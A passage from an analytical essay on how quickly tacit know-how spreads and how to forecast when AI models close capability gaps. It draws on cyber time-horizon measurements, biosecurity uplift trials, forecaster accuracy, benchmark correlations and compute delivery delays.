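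The trial also doesn't test Ouagrham-Gormley's main claim. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. They also separated the tasks, so participants who reached the virus task got the DNA they needed ready-made. Nobody had to raise money, recruit a team or keep the work secret. Even if a model taught every individual technique perfectly, the organisation would still have to solve those problems.

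### What money has bought quickly

Well-funded rivals have acquired knowledge fastest when somebody had already put it into a form others could copy. Fuchs's description reached Moscow before the first bomb went off, and open-weight models have recently caught up with older closed ones in four to seven months. Finished parts are nearly as easy to acquire if someone will sell them, since the buyer benefits from the maker's skill without having to learn it. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now a laboratory can buy a machine that does the work.

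Hiring experts has brought results within years, but only in the experts' own speciality. China's recruits helped it produce EUV light, but the mirrors that an EUV machine also needs depend on a different company's experience. To build a product that requires hundreds of specialities, a buyer has to find the right people for each one, and may not discover that a speciality is missing until the machine fails.

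Know-how has been slowest to buy when each attempt takes a long time to make and check. A developer can test a distilled model on thousands of questions in an afternoon, but if a mirror takes three months to make and the twentieth is the first good one, a team that makes one at a time will need five years. A richer team could make several at once, but as with von Hippel's Danish bakery, it would learn less from each failure before starting the next, so a bigger budget shortens the wait much less than proportionally.

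An AI system that learns such a skill would change how much others must pay to acquire it later. Suppose a steel company spends five years teaching a model to run its old furnaces. A competitor that can question the model could collect much of that judgement without hiring any furnace operators. If the company keeps the model on its own machines and lets no outsiders question it, the competitor still has to hire operators.

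## Can the closing date be forecast?

A forecaster can extend a trend to estimate when a compute gap will close, but has to treat the arrival of missing knowledge as something that could happen in any month. Past predictions about AI give some idea of how well each method works.

### A trend and a random event

AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, in the time a human expert would need, beyond which the model's success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 16 minutes when it is limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. To manage tasks that take an expert 4 hours and 16 minutes, which is 16 times as long, models would need their horizon to double four times. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, so the gap would take 32 months to close. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which gives about 19 months.

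Suppose the task also requires something no model knows, such as how one plant's safety system responds to a fault. The hazard rate h is the chance per year that somebody supplies this knowledge, given nobody has done so yet. If h is constant, the chance that the gap is still open after t years is e^(−ht), and the median wait is (ln 2)/h. All the hazard rates in this section are invented for illustration. With h = 0.2, the median is 3.5 years, and the 80% range is about 6 months to 11.5 years.

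If the task requires both compute and knowledge, it becomes possible only when both have arrived. On the 4.7-month trend, compute is sufficient after 19 months, so the chance of success by month 24 is the chance that the knowledge has arrived by then, which is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. On the 8-month trend the chance is zero, because compute takes 32 months. But the median time for the gap to close is 3.5 years on either trend, and a better estimate of the compute trend would not change it, because compute will be sufficient by then in both cases.

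If five suppliers work independently, each with a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, their combined rate is 1.0 and the median wait for the knowledge drops to about 8 months. The knowledge then has a 79% chance of arriving before the compute does, so the compute trend is again useful for forecasting the closing date.

The calculation depends heavily on the suppliers being independent and on the rate being constant. Each row of this table changes one of those assumptions:

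| Assumption about the missing knowledge | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, constant rate of 0.2 | 3.5 years | 6 months to 11.5 years |
| Five independent suppliers, 0.2 each | 8 months | 5 weeks to 2.3 years |
| The same five, but all first need one permission, which arrives at a rate of 0.2 | 4.6 years | 1.3 to 12.6 years |
| One supplier, and the rate is equally likely to be 0.38 or 0.02 | 5.8 years | 7 months to 80 years |
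| One supplier, three stages in a row, each with a rate of 0.6 | 4.5 years | 1.8 to 8.9 years |

The third row would apply if, for example, five companies that want to record furnace operators all had to wait for one trade union to agree.

The rate may also change with time. In the fourth row, the average of the two possible rates is still 0.2, but the forecaster doesn't know whether the gap is easy or hard. Every year without success makes a hard gap more likely, and after five such years the estimated rate has fallen to 0.07. In the last row, the rate rises with time because the work has to pass through three stages. The average wait is five years, as in the first row, but once a forecaster learns that two stages are complete, the median time left is 14 months.

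### Predictions that were too slow

The hacking trend gave a poor forecast even though missing knowledge was not the obvious problem. Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in November 2025, with the estimated doubling time of 8 months, would have put models at 4 hours and 16 minutes in July 2028. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with the same token limit, succeeded every time on all six of its tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Starting from a model with twice Sonnet's horizon would have removed only one of the four doublings, moving the forecast 8 months earlier.

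The 4.7-month estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but this only tests whether the existing points are consistent with each other. AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction. It also has few human timings for the six longest tasks, so their real length is uncertain.

Predictions about biology were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best general forecasters. Participants predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists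 on the test by April 2025, within months of the survey.

*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, had already matched the median virologist. The participants may not have known this. If they had, they would probably have expected AI to match a top team within a few more model generations. They may also have judged the test's difficulty by how long people take to become virologists, which is a bad guide if much of the knowledge it requires is in published papers.

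Erdil gives older examples of forecasters who relied too much on current abilities. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do, and it did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil chose these cases to support his argument, so they do not show how often forecasters are too pessimistic.

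### A prediction that was too fast

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with novices, expecting AI to help much more than it seems to have done. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, break the predictions down by group:

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
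|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The predictions of 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, though the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, which would fit Collins's observation that experts do important things without realising it.

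The two errors suggest that people find it hard to predict both when a model will be able to answer questions about an experiment and when it will enable a beginner to perform one. The forecasts put success on the written test too late and success on the practical test too early. This pattern would be expected if published knowledge becomes available to models quickly but practical skill does not. However, there is only one example of each error, and the beginners used AI models from mid-2025.

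Even two written tests in the same field can lead to different conclusions about whether a gap has closed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares several models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions and on 108 questions about errors in common laboratory protocols. Every model beat the average human score of 40% on the virology questions, but none reached the 42% median of 19 experienced scientists on the protocol questions. A forecast that AI would match experts at laboratory troubleshooting by 2025 could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on the test.

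After learning the trial's result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, but such close agreement doesn't show that the forecasters were right. If the true success rate were 7%, a trial with 77 people in the AI group could easily produce any result from about 1% to 13%. The virology test is also a reason to doubt that progress will be so slow.

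Predictions of the danger itself changed less than one might expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. After o3 did so, Parry and colleagues surveyed their own 77 forecasters. The forecasters' median estimate was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they knew how the trial had turned out.

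The two surveys had different participants, and the later one also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, the comparison suggests that people may find a threshold less alarming once a model has passed it. The 77 participants also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

### How far fields lag behind one another

If knowledge-poor fields always lagged behind software by the same amount, a forecaster could take the software trend and add a fixed delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides some evidence on this. METR took nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), estimated how long each task takes a person, and calculated time horizons from published scores. METR's main horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it assumes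 that the success rate on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + e^(β log₂(t/h))),

where h here stands for the model's time horizon and β for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's usual β of 0.6, a model with a horizon of one hour succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks.

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes and doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

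A forecast based on a fixed two-year delay would not have worked for driving. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double its performance. In that time, a field that doubles every four months improves 32-fold, so the gap between them grows by a factor of 16. None of the fields METR examined had clearly stopped improving exponentially, but their rates vary too much for one delay to fit them all.

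A lag also does not show what the model lacks. OSWorld, the paper behind one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. More knowledge of the software would not have fixed those. METR also had data on few fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether weak fields tend to catch up. It notes that its benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, and that benchmark creators may choose fields where they expect progress soon.

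Time horizons are least useful where a task is short but depends on a fact the model lacks. A supervisor at a water-treatment plant could name the right valve in seconds, while a model that can do hours-long programming tasks could still get it wrong. METR found a weaker version of this problem on difficult science questions, where the time people needed barely predicted whether the best models succeeded. It advises against using time horizons where a task's length does not predict its difficulty.

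METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a horizon describes what someone with little context, such as a new hire or an outside contractor, could do. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Much of what separates that employee from a newcomer is presumably site-specific knowledge, so even a very long horizon would be weak evidence that the knowledge gap at a plant has closed.

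The horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart. At four months per doubling, this adds 14 months of uncertainty to any date calculated from the horizon.

### One ability or many

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, and it was almost as high across categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds on this pattern by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. If a single general ability explained the pattern, a forecaster could predict that ability and use it to estimate when the gap in each field would close.

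Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, which gives every benchmark a positive weight, captures about half of that variation. The second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score higher on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude.

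Part of the general factor may only reflect when models were released. Suppose developers improve models' mathematics and biology separately, with no transfer between the two, but at the same average speed. A model's two scores then differ only through chance variation, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each. If progress over several years gives the models' average scores a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between the subjects is 15²/(15² + 5²), or 0.90. Among models from a single year, whose average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is only 0.26. Epoch AI warns about this effect, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

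In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to separate the two influences using scores collected in July 2026. The data cover 96 model configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. In a factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few configurations the reduction could be due to chance.

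Zhu then predicted scores on each professional benchmark from the other 11. An average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variation. A version with three factors explained 81%, but its advantage disappeared under a different family of prediction methods. Release timing and model size alone explained 46%. A model's professional scores can therefore be predicted fairly well from its other scores, but not from its release date alone. Zhu also compared existing models, which is easier than predicting future ones.

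The general factor may be getting weaker as models specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the factor explained 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length. Krakauer treats the result as provisional because the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four.

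Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. The scores look almost the same in both. Epoch AI sees Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence, but adds that training on such data might still improve unrelated tasks.

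How to forecast the closing date depends on which world we are in. In the deep world, missing knowledge in a neglected field matters less as models improve in general, so the trend in the average score is a reasonable guide to the date. In the contingent world, a field's scores stop rising when developers stop paying for its data, even if the average keeps going up, so the date depends on the suppliers and their hazard rates.

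High correlations also provide little evidence about fields that nobody tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concluded that many current tests measure much the same thing. None of the benchmarks in these studies is known to depend on the unwritten habits of a particular workplace.

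### Delivery times for chips, but not for know-how

Forecasters know roughly how long it takes to obtain more compute, because companies do it repeatedly. Epoch AI has estimated the delay between planning an investment and being able to use it, with figures available in 2025:

| What the developer needs | Size of the investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
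| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay. Epoch AI estimates that, on its earlier trend, OpenAI's stock of compute would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but that longer delays move the date to about 2035. Compute trends are therefore also likely to slow, and a forecaster can at least estimate when. The delays vary too. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

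No comparable table exists for knowledge. The cases in earlier sections range from three months for a Danish bakery's cake to about 20 years for a measurement on sapphire, and neither figure helps much to forecast how long a furnace would take. Two data centres of the same size require similar chips, transformers and concrete, but the know-how for two furnaces may differ in who has it, whether they will share it, and how many attempts a learner needs.

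Even a careful record of past cases would take a long time to become useful. Suppose researchers follow a group of similar gaps for a total of 15 gap-years and see three of them close. The estimated hazard rate is 3/15, or 0.2 per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.58, so the median wait could be anything from 14 months to 17 years. The record would also have to include failed attempts, which companies and governments seldom publish.

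### Signs that a gap is about to close

Without a reliable rate, a forecaster can look for evidence that somebody is working on the gap and how far they have got. Some signs appear years before the gap closes, and others only near the end:

| Sign | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new data set covers the skill | Somebody has recorded what models lacked | Learning methods may not be ready, as with proteins |
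| A developer or state hires specialists | It knows whose knowledge it needs | The specialists may know only one part, as with China's chipmaking machine |
| Somebody buys equipment to test on | They have begun to experiment | Defenders and ordinary researchers buy the same equipment |
| Models improve sharply when given the right documents | They can use the knowledge and mainly lack access to it | The important part may not be in any document |

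Hiring is an early sign. China began recruiting chip experts years before its laboratory had a prototype. Teams probably buy test equipment later, since they first have to know what they want to try.

Testing a model with the missing documents gives the latest sign before a gap closes, and researchers can do it at any time. In an invented example, three successive models score 20%, 21% and 22% on a plant's maintenance tasks, but 28%, 51% and 79% when they also have the plant's records. Someone who follows only the ordinary scores would see almost no change. Once a company or a thief gives the third model the records, its score jumps by 57 points. Most of the progress behind that jump would have happened before anyone could see it in ordinary use.

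To turn a sign into a probability, a forecaster has to know how often the sign appears when the gap stays open. At a hazard rate of 0.2, the chance that a gap closes within a year is 18%. Suppose somebody buys test equipment before 60% of closings, and in 10% of cases where the gap stays open for the year. Seeing a purchase then raises the estimated chance from 18% to 57%, and knowing that nobody has made one lowers it to 9%. The 60% and 10% are also invented, because nobody has collected the real figures.

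Visible signs are more useful for forecasting progress by companies than by attackers. An AI developer advertises for experts and may announce a new data set, but attackers and secretive states try to hide their work. If outsiders notice only one in five purchases, seeing none lowers the chance from 18% to 17%.
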